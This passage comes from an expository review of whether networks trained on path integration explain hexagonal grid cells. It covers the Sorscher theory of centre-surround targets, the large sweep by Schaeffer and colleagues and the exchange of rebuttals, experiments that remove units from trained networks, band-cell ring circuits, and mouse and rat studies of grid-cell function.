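By 2018, trained networks had produced square lattices and loose arrangements of blobs, but not the clean hexagons of real grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation for all three patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and expanded on it in a 2023 paper. Their explanation concerns the last step in such networks, where one layer of connections turns the activity of the hidden units into the position targets.

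Suppose that a hidden unit has activity g(x) at position x, and that the targets are simulated place cells with activities p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on. Sorscher and colleagues held the overall strength of g fixed, gave the connection to each target its best possible weight, and asked which map g leaves the smallest error. It is the map that maximizes

Σₓ Σₓ′ g(x) S(x, x′) g(x′), where S(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x′).

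Here n is the number of place cells, and S measures how similar the target codes are at two positions. A unit is most useful if its activity is similar at positions with similar codes and opposite at pairs of positions where S is negative.

If the place cells cover the arena evenly and all have the same round shape, S depends only on the distance between the two positions. The best maps are then plane waves, which are parallel stripes of activity that rise and fall like a cosine. The arena's walls make this an approximation, but a good one. The value of a wave is the power of the place cells' shape at that wave's spatial frequency, or roughly how much of the shape consists of stripes that fine. Because the shape is round, the direction of the stripes doesn't affect the value, so all waves of the best frequency are equally good. These waves form a ring on a plot of horizontal against vertical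 frequency.

A plain Gaussian bump, the target in DeepMind's network, has its greatest power at frequency zero, which corresponds to uniform activity and not to a pattern. Sorscher and colleagues gave their place cells an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround instead. The target for the cell centred on cᵢ was

pᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2σ₁²) / Z₁ − exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2σ₂²) / Z₂,

where σ₂ is larger than σ₁, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums of the corresponding exponentials over all the cells. The first term is DeepMind's target and the second is a wider version of it. The fraction in each term is known as a softmax, so the whole expression is a difference of softmaxes. Away from the walls, its strength at frequency k (2π divided by the wavelength) is proportional to

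exp(−σ₁²k² / 2) − exp(−σ₂²k² / 2).

The two terms cancel for very broad stripes, where k is near zero, and both vanish for very fine stripes. The strength peaks in between, so the most useful waves lie on a ring of fixed radius.

The size of the ring relative to the room explains the square and irregular patterns. In a square room, the waves that fit are approximately those with a whole number of periods along each wall. A ring of radius 1 passes only through the waves (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their opposites, which run parallel to the walls and add up to a square lattice. Sorscher and colleagues explain Cueva and Wei's square grids this way, as the result of very broad targets. A ring of radius 5 passes through (5, 0), (0, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3) and their mirror images. Any mixture of these waves encodes the targets equally well, so a network with no further constraint forms irregular patches like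 those in DeepMind's network.

Finally, neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so Sorscher and colleagues added a penalty for negative activity and expanded it as a power series in g. The cubic term breaks the tie between the waves on the ring. The product of three waves, averaged over the room, is zero unless their frequency vectors add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length do this only if they point 120 degrees apart. Reversing a vector doesn't change the orientation of its stripes, so the three sets of stripes lie at 60 degrees to one another, and their sum is the hexagonal lattice of the standard grid-cell formula.

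This mixture suits a neuron because a neuron's activity can't fall below zero. Two waves of height 1 at right angles have a sum that ranges from −2 to 2, while three such waves at 60 degrees, with their peaks aligned, form a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal pattern has higher peaks and shallower troughs, so it loses less under this constraint.

The simulations matched the theory's predictions. Sorscher and colleagues trained a single-layer network, a copy of DeepMind's LSTM, and a simple recurrent network. With broad targets and no surround, all three formed square lattices. Adding a surround produced irregular patterns, and also preventing negative values produced hexagonal ones. In the recurrent network, this meant replacing tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

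This derivation does not use velocity. The single-layer network, based on earlier work by Dordek and colleagues (2016), had no movement input and did not integrate anything. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that it is a counterexample to the idea that grid cells alone imply path integration.

### Path integration beyond the arena

Sorscher and colleagues' main model did track position. It had 4,096 recurrent units, received velocities, and learned to output the activity of 512 centre-surround place cells in DeepMind's 2.2 m arena. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, it also kept tracking position beyond the walls. Strengthening the penalty improved tracking outside the arena, until the penalty became too strong for the network to learn the task. Small weights probably help because they discourage the network from learning special rules for particular parts of the arena.

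Weight decay and the ban on negative activity had largely separate effects. At every strength of weight decay, networks with the ban had higher grid scores than networks without it, but both kinds of network could track position accurately inside the arena. The training task therefore did not require hexagonal activity patterns.

The trained network resembled the attractor account in more than its rate maps. Sorscher and colleagues found that the activity patterns that stayed constant while the animal was still formed a torus, as in the recordings by Gardner and colleagues. The match was partial, since the six dimensions that showed the torus most clearly held 52% of the variation in the network's activity, and many units had irregular maps rather than grid-like ones. The connections of any single unit looked disordered. But when the researchers arranged the units on a sheet according to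 their firing patterns and averaged the connections, they found that units excited their near neighbours and inhibited more distant ones, a pattern that modellers had previously put in by hand.

This is the best evidence that training produced more than hexagonal patterns, but it doesn't show that having to track position caused those patterns.

### A test on 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network is to form grids if it learns path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks in the same 2.2 m arena, giving each one a starting position and a series of velocities.

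They varied the type of recurrent network (four kinds), the activation function (four, including tanh and ReLU), the training algorithm, the error function, the dropout, the weight penalty and the random starting point. They also varied the target, including the width of the firing fields, the size of the surround and the number of fields per cell for place-cell-like targets. Testing every combination was impractical, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers, which favoured the theory they were criticizing.

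A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. The grid test was deliberately lenient, counting a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks passed the navigation test, but few passed the grid test, and the difference depended most on the target.

| Target | What the network had to output | Lattices? |
|---|---|---|
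| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | No |
| Polar | Distance and angle | No |
| Gaussian | Place cells with a single bump | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | Bump minus a wider bump of the same height | No |
| Difference of softmaxes | Bump minus a wider bump, each scaled to the same total | Yes, with suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, mixed cells | As above, but with several fields and widths | No |

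The units with the highest scores in the Gaussian networks were often false positives, with just three fields in a triangle.

The scaling of the two difference targets matters, even though they sound nearly identical. If the centre and surround have equal heights, the wider surround outweighs the centre, so most of the target's power falls at frequency zero and there is no useful ring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers from the Stanford group described this equal-height version while their code used softmaxes, so anyone who followed the written description would have obtained no grids.

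The overall proportion of networks with grids is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on how many networks the researchers trained with each target, and the theory never predicted hexagons from most of them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more serious test by varying the heights of the two Gaussians across the range where the theory does predict grids. Most of those networks scored no better than filtered noise. In one dense sweep, a single run out of 1,086 scored higher than the networks with softmax targets, but two other runs with the same settings and different random seeds did poorly. The ring appears to be necessary for a lattice in these networks, but it isn't enough.

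### Why there was one module, and who chose its spacing

DeepMind's team had presented the ratio between its clusters of grid spacings as a point of agreement with the brain. But in the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on softmax targets, the spacing resulted from a parameter the programmer had chosen. The grid spacing rose steadily as they increased the width of the target's centre. The formula for the ring predicts this, since doubling both widths doubles the favoured wavelength.

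Almost every run produced a single module. Schaeffer and colleagues tried many target widths and treated the resulting spacings as if they belonged to the modules of one animal. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 found in rats.

A single ring explains why one spacing dominates, but not why a network would lack several modules despite their advantages. Dorrell and Whittington trace this to the way the network is graded. Each output in these models is a weighted sum of the hidden units, which makes poor use of a code that depends on combinations. In the corridor with modules of period 3 and period 4, for example, position 7 has the code (1, 3). An output that should be active only at position 7 can add the unit for remainder 1 to the unit for remainder 3, but it will also be half active at positions 1, 4 and 10, which share the first remainder,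 and at 3 and 11, which share the second. It needs a further, nonlinear step to respond only to the combination.

Dorrell and Whittington add that such linear error functions reward a network for pushing apart positions it already distinguishes well, when it would do better to separate those it still confuses. Networks have formed several modules without their designers building them in, but under different training objectives, which a later section describes.

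The mixed cells in the last row of the table are the most relevant to biology. Real place cells vary in field width, many have several fields, and they cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards. Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that worked best for grids and gave each target cell one or more fields (four on average), with widths from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks tracked position as accurately as before but no longer developed grids.

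### The exchange of rebuttals

The Stanford group replied within months. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) argued that their critics had confirmed the theory, because the networks had reliably formed hexagonal grids under the conditions where the theory expects them, and had formed none where it expects none. This is a good answer to the charge of fragility, since a theory that predicts which targets will fail to produce grids is more informative than one that predicts grids for every target. The failures with coordinates or with equal-height Gaussians therefore count in the theory's favour.

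The critics replied that fine-tuning had never been their complaint. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued that the Stanford theory is "a theory of Fourier structure in supervised targets". It predicts hexagons from the shape of the targets whether or not the network integrates velocity, and the special targets don't make the network track position any better. In the critics' view, researchers had chosen the targets because they produce grids and then reported the grids as a natural result of path integration.

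They also complained about emphasis. The highlights of the 2023 paper state that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative firing develop hexagonal grid cells, but don't mention the surround. The objection to the highlights is fair, although the short summary on the same page calls centre-surround outputs essential.

Much of the rest of the exchange concerned particular experiments:

- **Gaussian targets.** The Stanford group released code in which plain Gaussian targets led to square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it used a more elaborate LSTM, similar to DeepMind's, with 50% dropout. Lowering the dropout, or changing the learning rate or the training algorithm, removed the lattices without harming position tracking. In the simpler recurrent network, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm and found neither square nor hexagonal lattices beyond what filtered noise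 would give.
- **Hexagons against squares.** The theory predicts that a ban on negative activity favours hexagons. With the recommended softmax targets, switching from tanh to ReLU did raise the scores for hexagonal symmetry. But it raised the scores for square symmetry by more, and some units in the same networks had visibly square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues had trained these networks 20 times longer than the Stanford group had, so too little training is an unlikely cause.
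- **Target width.** The Stanford group reported that grids were robust to the width of the softmax targets, but had tested only 11 to 13 cm. The critics had tested 8 to 20 cm and seen grids vanish. They repeated the test with 4,096 units, to match the Stanford network, and the sensitivity remained.

Based on these results, the theory predicts well where grids will not appear but is unreliable about where they will. This is unsurprising because the derivation considers a single unit with a fixed map of space and ideal output weights, while a recurrent network has to build its map during training, through thousands of units that affect one another.

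Recordings can test whether real place cells resemble the targets. The theory needs the place-cell population to be translation-invariant, meaning that the similarity between its activity at two positions depends only on where they are relative to each other, not on where they are in the room. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), by Schaeffer, Khona and others, checked this using 320 sessions of calcium imaging, which records neural activity as flashes of light. They concluded that the assumption is unlikely to hold, and that individual place cells are unlikely to have the inhibitory surround. Sorscher and colleagues had allowed that any stable set of spatial signals with the right similarity structure would serve as well as place cells, but nobody has yet identified such signals in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington regard the surround as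 a deeper problem for the theory than its sensitivity to settings.

Dorrell and Whittington, who have a competing theory, also credit path integration with aligning the lattices of hexagonal units. When a network only has to encode centre-surround targets, its hexagonal units fall into two groups whose lattices are rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, a split not seen in animals. When the network must also integrate velocity, the lattices line up, as they do in a real module. This makes sense because a grid module's simple update rule works only if the cells' firing patterns are shifted copies of one another.

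The critics are therefore right that path integration does not produce the hexagons in these networks, since the targets and the ban on negative activity are enough to produce them. But path integration helps turn a collection of hexagonal units into a module, and a collection with mixed orientations is a poor model of grid cells. The large sweep could not detect this contribution because it measured only whether a network had any unit with a high grid score.

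### From a trained network to the purpose of a brain circuit

The dispute matters to neuroscientists because many of them would like to infer that if a network trained on some task develops the same responses as a brain region, the region may have evolved to do that task. Schaeffer and colleagues object that different tasks can lead to the same responses, and that a brain and an artificial network may solve the same task in different ways.

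Dordek's network formed units with hexagonal firing patterns even though it had no path integration to do. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes the reverse case, a model that integrates its path without forming any grid cells. Its designers say this doesn't rule out grid cells as the brain's path integrator. It shows that other spatial cells could integrate paths, and that a network needs extra constraints before it will use grid cells.

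Peer reviewers discussed the problem in comments that the journal *eLife* published alongside Dorrell and Whittington's review in 2026. One reviewer distinguished two sound uses of a trained network. Researchers who already know the biological constraints can build them in and see which task yields grid cells, which gives evidence about the cells' function. Researchers who already know the function can fix the task and see which constraints yield grid cells, which gives evidence about the biology. The reviewer objected that Sorscher and others who built similar models try to do both at once. Researchers who can adjust the constraints until grids appear will tend to find some that work for the task they had in mind, and might have found others for a different task.

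Dorrell and Whittington rejected this division. They replied that nearly every theory has parameters or assumptions that must be fitted to data, and that if a model works only within a narrow range, it predicts that the brain lies in that range. They had never found the sensitivity to parameters "as damning as Schaeffer et al. argued". They are right on that point, because evolution could have settled on an unusual value. But their defence works only if someone can measure the value independently. For the centre-surround targets, the available measurements count against the required value, so the reviewer's concern applies fully to this model.

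The reviewers also thought that Dorrell and Whittington had overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells serve path integration. Dorrell and Whittington conceded this but still think path integration is the best explanation, based on the combined evidence from experiments that disrupt grid cells, attractor models that predicted the wiring, and trained networks. The trained networks can add only modest support, because their designers knew in advance what grid cells looked like. *Hexagons all the way down* also describes the link between grid cells and path integration in the early models as weak.

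One way to avoid the problem is to derive the grid pattern mathematically instead of training a network. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* assumes that the order in which cells fire must identify the animal's path through two-dimensional space. It proves that the cells' firing must then repeat across space, and that the most economical solution, with seven cells, is a hexagonal lattice. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so the result cannot depend on an unreported training setting such as the learning rate. Critics can still dispute the assumptions, and Dorrell and Whittington doubt that it is realistic to reduce each neuron to the region in which it is active.

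Researchers also judge these networks by how well their units predict recordings from real neurons. A 2021 study by Nayebi and colleagues, including several of the Stanford group, reported that networks with softmax targets predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that some networks scored higher because their units varied in more independent ways, which makes each neuron easier to fit, rather than because they shared a mechanism with the brain. They estimated this variety for each type of network and found that networks with more of it tended to have higher published scores. Two other groups found the same relationship in models of vision and hearing. This correlation doesn't prove that the scores are uninformative about mechanism, but it is consistent with the Stanford group's own finding that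 random maps predicted entorhinal neurons just as well.

Successful predictions are harder to dismiss when they were made before the data existed. The attractor models implied that grid cells would keep their relations to one another across environments and during sleep, and experimenters later confirmed this. Schaeffer and colleagues want trained networks to meet the same standard. Candidates include Cueva and Wei's proposal about rats raised in a square enclosure. Another comes from the small differences in orientation and spacing that Redman and colleagues (2025) measured among grid cells within a single module. The idealized theory does not allow for these differences because it treats the cells' firing patterns as identical except for a shift in position. One of the *eLife* reviewers noted that Sorscher's recurrent network shows a loosely similar spread. Because nobody had tuned the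 network to produce that spread, it is better evidence that the network resembles the brain than the hexagonal firing patterns are.

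## Whether grid cells do the position tracking, in networks and in animals

A unit with a hexagonal rate map carries information about position, but other units may have worked that position out. In the attractor model, grid cells do the tracking themselves, because movement signals push their pattern of activity along. Researchers can test whether a trained network works this way by removing its grid-like units and measuring how far its position estimate goes wrong. (DeepMind's silencing test of 2018 did not address this, because the silenced units only passed on what the LSTM had already computed.)

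In 2023, Schøyen and colleagues found that a standard recurrent network could still track position without its grid-like units. As Dorrell and Whittington summarize the result, the network had also learned band-like units, which fire in parallel stripes, and these seemed to do the tracking. Pettersen and colleagues found much the same. These results surprised Dorrell and Whittington, who think grid cells are for path integration.

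### Removing units from trained networks

Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Not so griddy*, also ran removal experiments. They used the Stanford group's code to train five networks, each with 4,096 recurrent units and 512 place-cell targets, in the usual 2.2 m arena. They then scored how closely each unit resembled a grid cell, a border cell and a band cell. No standard band score existed, so they compared each unit's rate map with smooth stripes of many widths and directions and used the highest correlation as the score.

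For each cell type, they removed the highest-scoring 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of units by cutting their connections to the rest of the recurrent layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of units at random, ten times per network.

Removing the most grid-like 5% of units (about 205) did not raise the position error significantly more than removing random units did (p = 0.11). Removing the most grid-like 10% or more (about 410 to 1,024 units) did raise it more than random removal. Removing band-like or border-like units raised the error more than random removal at every level, with p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ each time. That is the lowest p-value the test can give when comparing 5 results with 50, so at each level every network that had lost its band-like units did worse than all of the randomly damaged ones.

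This supports Schøyen's group on the importance of band-like units, but it doesn't show that a network can do without grid-like ones. The comparison also has two weaknesses. Redman and colleagues removed equal numbers of each type, not equal shares. If a network had many grid-like units and few band-like ones, losing 205 grid-like ones would do less harm. The types also overlapped, since the units with the highest band and border scores had some grid structure. Some of the harm from removing "band" units may therefore come from losing that grid structure.

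Redman and colleagues mainly set out to train networks that track two moving agents at once. These networks had lower grid scores, and many of their most grid-like units fired in a honeycomb pattern instead of at the points of a lattice. Their joint activity showed no clear torus. Removing the most grid-like units never did more harm than removing random ones. Yet the networks could also track a single agent without further training, with an error below 10 cm.

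A network can therefore track position with only a weak grid code, and the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* does so without forming any grid cells. A strong band code may not be necessary either, because removing band-like units from the two-agent networks did only slightly more harm than removing random units, and only at the 5% and 10% levels.

### How two rings can track a position

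Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, pruned connections instead of units. They sorted the units of a trained network into types by their rate maps, then cut the connections between types to trace how information flowed. Velocity went first to the band-like units. Band-like and grid-like units then tracked position together, and the grid-like units passed the result to the output. This gives grid-like units a larger role than the removal experiment by Schøyen's group does. The two findings could still be compatible, because the output layer in networks of this design receives connections from every recurrent unit and might be able to compute position from the band-like units alone.

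Chu and colleagues explain the band-like units as parts of ring circuits. The ring described earlier for heading has a bump of activity that moves when the animal turns. The same circuit can track movement along one compass direction if its input is the animal's speed in that direction. If **e** is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction, **v** is the velocity and λ is the distance that takes the bump once round the ring, then in a short time Δt the bump's angle θ changes by

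Δθ = (2π/λ)(**e** · **v**)Δt.

Suppose λ is 60 cm and the ring tracks eastward movement. When the animal walks 20 cm east, the bump moves a third of the way around the ring, but when the animal walks north, the bump does not move. Each cell on the ring therefore fires along north–south lines spaced 60 cm apart. Its rate map shows stripes, which makes it a band cell.

One ring does not track movement along its stripes, so the circuit needs a second ring for another direction, say 60 degrees from the first. A walk of 20 cm east counts as 10 cm in that direction and moves the second bump a sixth of the way round its ring. Together, the two bumps give the animal's position within a repeating tile, as a grid module does.

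A grid-like unit can then get its pattern from the rings without tracking position itself. If it receives input from one cell on each ring and fires only when both are active, it fires where their stripes cross. Two sets of equally spaced stripes at 60 degrees cross at the points of a triangular lattice with spacing λ/sin 60°, or about 69 cm in this example. Other pairs of ring cells produce the same lattice, shifted, so the units form a module with a single orientation.

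Rings at right angles would track position equally well, but their stripes would cross to form a square lattice. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the hexagons to the training error, which favours them for the reasons given in the previous section. On this account, the need to track position produces the bands, and the position targets turn them into grids.

*CANNs* (2026) describes a software toolkit for attractor networks that includes a larger version of this layout. One contributor also worked on the original model. By default, the larger version has five modules, each with its own band cells, grid cells and 30 place cells, and the place cells combine the band and grid signals. The programmers specify the modules, so the toolkit shows how the parts could fit together but not whether a network would learn this arrangement.

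### Circuits with 225 to 900 neurons

Rings need fewer neurons than sheets. To distinguish 20 steps in each of two directions, two rings need 40 cells, while a sheet with a cell for every combination needs 400. Chu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much this saving helps in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*. They built three attractor circuits by hand: one with only bands, one with only grids, and one in which bands fed a sheet of grid cells. Each circuit had five modules and a total of 225, 400, 625 or 900 neurons.

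Each circuit started with the correct position, then tracked a random walk of 1,200 steps around a square arena using only velocities with a little noise added. The researchers calculated position directly from the activity of the band or grid cells, with no trained decoder, and averaged the error over 30 walks.

The band-only circuit tracked position accurately with 225 neurons and improved as it grew. With 225 or 400 neurons, the grid-only circuit made errors roughly ten times larger. It needed 900 neurons to come close to the accuracy of the band-only circuit with 225. With at least 400 neurons, the combined circuit's accuracy was between those of the other two.

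These neuron budgets put the grid-only circuit at a severe disadvantage. Each of its five modules had five sheets, four to push the pattern and one to hold it, so with 225 neurons in total, each sheet had only nine, arranged three by three. Even with 900 neurons, a sheet was only six by six. Burak and Fiete simulated a sheet of 128 by 128, and Dorrell and Whittington put a real grid module at thousands of neurons. Chu and colleagues also tuned the strength of each circuit's velocity input on the 900-neuron version and kept it for the smaller ones, so poor tuning may explain some of the error in the small grid circuits. The neurons had no noise, although noise is the main reason an attractor network needs to be large.

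The comparison establishes that bands need few neurons. It is weaker evidence that a rat, with tens of thousands of grid cells, needs to save neurons this way. Saving neurons is also not an obvious reason for a trained network with 4,096 units to use rings.

### What the band account leaves for grid cells

If bands track position, grid cells need another purpose. Chu and colleagues propose that they represent distance. Someone who walks 30 m east and 40 m north ends up 50 m from the start in a straight line (the Euclidean distance), but has covered 70 m along the two axes (the Manhattan distance). In their proposal, a code made of two sets of stripes at right angles reflects the Manhattan distance, while a hexagonal code reflects the Euclidean distance because it treats all directions nearly alike.

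To test this, the researchers trained networks that had no movement to track. Each network turned a pair of coordinates into the activity of 32 units. The difference between the activity patterns for two nearby positions had to match the distance between those positions. Networks trained on Euclidean distance developed units with higher grid scores, while those trained on Manhattan distance developed units with higher band scores. This difference held across ten pairs of networks, and also when the researchers removed an input stage that had favoured repeating patterns.

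They also constructed ideal populations of each cell type and checked which distance fitted better. For the hexagonal population, the error was 0.18 with Euclidean distance and 0.33 with Manhattan distance. For the bands, it was 0.22 with Euclidean and 0.08 with Manhattan. The result for bands depends a good deal on how the researchers measured the distance between patterns. They used the ordinary distance for the grid population, but for the bands they calculated a distance for each set of stripes and added the two, which is how Manhattan distance is defined. The ordinary measure would have given Euclidean distances for small movements through two sets of stripes too, by Pythagoras's theorem.

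The trained networks don't have this problem, so they are better evidence. However, Dorrell and Whittington point out that when a network only has to preserve distances, its hexagonal units split into two orientations, as they did with centre-surround targets. A need to represent distance could therefore explain why the firing fields are hexagonal, but not why all the cells in a module share an orientation.

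### Disrupting grid cells in animals

Experimenters can't delete the 205 most grid-like neurons from a mouse, but they can damage or alter the region that contains them. This gives causal evidence about the region. How much that evidence reveals about grid cells depends on what else the intervention changed.

Lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex impair path integration, but they destroy many kinds of cell at once. Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017) used a more selective, genetic method in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*. They removed NMDA receptors, which let neurons respond to the chemical messenger glutamate, from the part of the brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted the firing of grid cells while other spatially selective cells in that region and in the hippocampus kept working, and the mice became worse at path integration.

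This is the best causal evidence that animals need grid cells for the task, though researchers disagree about how selectively the manipulation affected them. Dorrell and Whittington call it the most precise of the experiments that disrupt grid cells. *Spatial memory deficits in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2023 review, reports that the manipulation made the grids less regular and also reduced spatial selectivity among the region's main neurons. Clark and Nolan, whose recordings are discussed below, told reviewers who asked about direct tests of grid cells that they knew of no manipulation that affects grid cells alone.

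Nolan's laboratory tried to target a single cell type in *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning* (2018). Mice ran along a virtual track and had to stop at a rewarded spot. Silencing the output of stellate cells, a type that probably includes the grid cells, impaired the mice's performance whether or not a cue marked the spot. Stellate cells therefore do more than support path integration, but the experiment can't separate the role of grid cells from that of other stellate cells.

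Mice with a mutation that models Alzheimer's disease also have impaired grid cells. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* (2022) tested whether such mice ran straight back to their refuge after finding a food pellet in complete darkness. When adult mice with the mutation first reached the wall, they were at the refuge 29% of the time, compared with 57% for healthy adults. The mutation probably caused the deficit, but it affects much more than grid cells. The link to grid cells is only a correlation, and the researchers had recorded the grid cells in a different group of mice.

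Even an experiment that disrupted only grid cells would not rule out the idea that band cells track position. In the circuit that Chu and colleagues found in their trained network, grid-like units output the final position, so an animal with the same circuit would get lost without its grid cells even if band cells had added up all its movements. The mouse experiments do count against a closer parallel between animals and the network Schøyen's group studied, which could track position without grid-like units.

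### What grid cells do while an animal navigates

Recordings are more specific than lesions because experimenters can pick out the grid cells individually. They are also purely correlational.

Clark and Nolan, in *Anchoring of grid fields selectively enhances localisation by path integration* (2023), used the same virtual track. Grid cells fired at the same places along the track on some runs, but on others they fired at regular intervals of distance run, regardless of where the track began. Mice did equally well in both cases when a cue marked the reward. When they had to find an unmarked reward by judging how far they had run, they did better if the firing was anchored to the track. One reviewer noted that other cells in the region divided between the two modes in similar proportions, so the whole region may switch at once, with no special role for the grid cells. The reviewer also asked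 whether the firing or the behaviour changed first, which the study hadn't established.

Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) studied a two-dimensional version of the problem in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*. They trained 17 mice to leave a home base, find a lever on a round arena, press it and return home for food. The researchers rotated the arena between trials and moved the lever every few trials. On trials in complete darkness, the mice made larger errors on the way home, and these errors grew with the length of the search, as one would expect if the mice were adding up their own movements.

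When the mice were foraging at random, the 931 grid cells had normal lattices, and rate maps from two sessions had a typical correlation of 0.81. During the homing task, the lattices unexpectedly disappeared from the rate maps, and the correlation between foraging and dark trials was 0.01. Yet pairs of cells that fired together during foraging still did so in the dark, and pairs that fired at different times still fired at different times.

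The grid score was low because the whole pattern shifted during each trial. On the way out, firing depended on where the mouse was in the arena. On the way back in darkness, it depended mainly on the distance from the lever, as though the mouse had started a new measurement there. Since the lever kept moving, averaging over trials blurred out the lattice. As on the wagon-wheel track, the module was working normally despite its low grid score.

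Peng and colleagues also decoded the direction of movement that the grid cells represented. This direction drifted away from the true one, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head for home. This is the closest match yet between errors in grid cells and errors in behaviour. It suggests that the mouse steers by the same estimate of direction that the grid cells represent, but that estimate could originate outside the grid cells.

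In 2026, a study in *Science* found that grid cells can also represent places where the animal isn't. Grid cell activity sweeps across an animal's surroundings about ten times a second, and researchers in Norway, including the Mosers, wanted to know what determines the direction of these sweeps. EARA's *Brain “GPS” cells determine where to go in rats* describes their experiment, in which rats chased food that moved fast and unpredictably. The grid cells' activity pointed toward the food. That could have reflected the rat's own movement, so the researchers picked out the rare moments when the food swung behind the rat and went the opposite way. The activity still pointed toward the food. The cells showed the same kind of activity when rats backed out of a dead-end corridor with no food to follow, which the researchers took as a sign of where the rat intended to direct its attention.

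The recordings don't fully support the headline, which came from a European association that promotes animal research. Nobody changed the grid cells' activity to see whether the rat would go somewhere else, so the cells might reflect a decision made in another part of the brain. The finding is compatible with path integration, since a circuit that can shift its pattern to follow a step can also shift it for a step the animal hasn't taken. But it does mean that grid cells don't simply track the animal's own position.

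### Where the movement signal arrives

The main evidence that grid cells track position themselves is the wiring described earlier between ordinary grid cells in the second layer of the entorhinal cortex and conjunctive cells in the third. The shifted connections would be odd if band cells had already tracked position. This evidence is correlational, since researchers inferred the connections from spike timing and did not cut any.

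No one has reported a trained network that tracks position with conjunctive grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that standard recurrent networks and brains probably use fundamentally different mechanisms, and they consider the reason an open question. A lack of band cells in the brain can't be the reason, because Krupic, Burgess and O'Keefe reported some in rats in 2012, in and around the entorhinal cortex.

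Chu and colleagues propose an experiment that could decide between the two accounts. If band cells do the tracking, blocking the self-motion signals that reach grid cells should barely affect an animal's navigation in the dark, while blocking those that reach band cells should ruin it. The attractor model predicts that blocking the signals to grid cells would also do serious harm. Chu and colleagues further predict that disturbing the grid cells themselves should mainly affect shortcuts and the learning of new maps, even if the animal can still add up its movements. The mice that Gill and colleagues tested got worse at path integration, which seems to count against this prediction. But running straight home is itself a kind of shortcut, so a mouse might have kept a good record of its movements and still failed to work out the direction home.

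## Networks trained on self-motion without position targets

Almost all the trained networks described so far learned from targets calculated from the agent's true position. In the disputed cases, the shape of those targets produced the hexagonal patterns. Several groups have since dropped the place-cell targets and constrained the network's internal code instead. The code must change correctly when the agent moves, it must distinguish one place from another, and each neuron's firing rate must be bounded and never negative. These constraints can be enough to produce several modules of grid-like units, although training still uses some information about position, in amounts that vary between models.

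### One matrix for each movement

Suppose N neurons represent position x by their activity g(x), and the agent makes a movement d. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, required that

g(x + d) = W(d) g(x)

for every position and every movement. W(d) is a matrix of N × N weights, so each neuron's new activity is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The matrix depends on the movement but not on the agent's location, which means that the matrix for "10 cm east" has to work everywhere. An agent with such a code can work out where an untried route leads by applying one matrix after another. After steps north, east and south, it can infer that a step west leads home, even if it has never gone that way.

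A place code can meet this requirement. On a circular track with eight places and one neuron for each, the matrix for one step clockwise passes each neuron's activity to its clockwise neighbour. The requirement is harder to meet when there are more places than neurons. With many places and only two neurons, each with one narrow firing field, both neurons are silent at most places. Any matrix multiplied by a vector of zeros gives zeros, so the activity could never restart.

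Two neurons can meet the requirement with waves. For a heading θ, let the first neuron's activity be cos nθ and the second's sin nθ. After a turn of δ, the activities are

cos n(θ + δ) = cos nδ · cos nθ − sin nδ · sin nθ,

sin n(θ + δ) = sin nδ · cos nθ + cos nδ · sin nθ.

The multipliers cos nδ and sin nδ depend only on the turn δ, so they can be the entries of W(δ). Here n must be a whole number, because a full turn has to restore the original code.

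Each further pair of neurons makes room for one more frequency. Using representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how matrices can stand for transformations, Dorrell and colleagues showed that every code that meets the requirement has this form. In two dimensions it is

g(x) = a₀ + Σᵢ [aᵢ sin(kᵢ·x) + bᵢ cos(kᵢ·x)],

where each kᵢ gives the direction and fineness of one set of stripes, and a₀, aᵢ and bᵢ specify how strongly each neuron responds to it. The constant a₀ takes up one dimension and every set of stripes takes up two, so there must be fewer than N/2 sets. A hundred neurons can share at most 49. A single narrow firing field in a large room is a sum of far more waves than that, so a small population has to use firing patterns that repeat or spread across the room.

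(The derivation assumes that the floor wraps around in both directions, like a very large torus, so that any small part of it is nearly flat. This torus is the space the agent walks on, unlike the one formed by the activity of a grid module.)

### Why the best waves form modules

The matrix rule alone permits many useless codes. Random mixtures of the allowed waves produce random blotches, and a code that never changes also passes, with a W that does nothing. Dorrell and colleagues therefore searched the permitted codes for the one that minimizes

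∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′.

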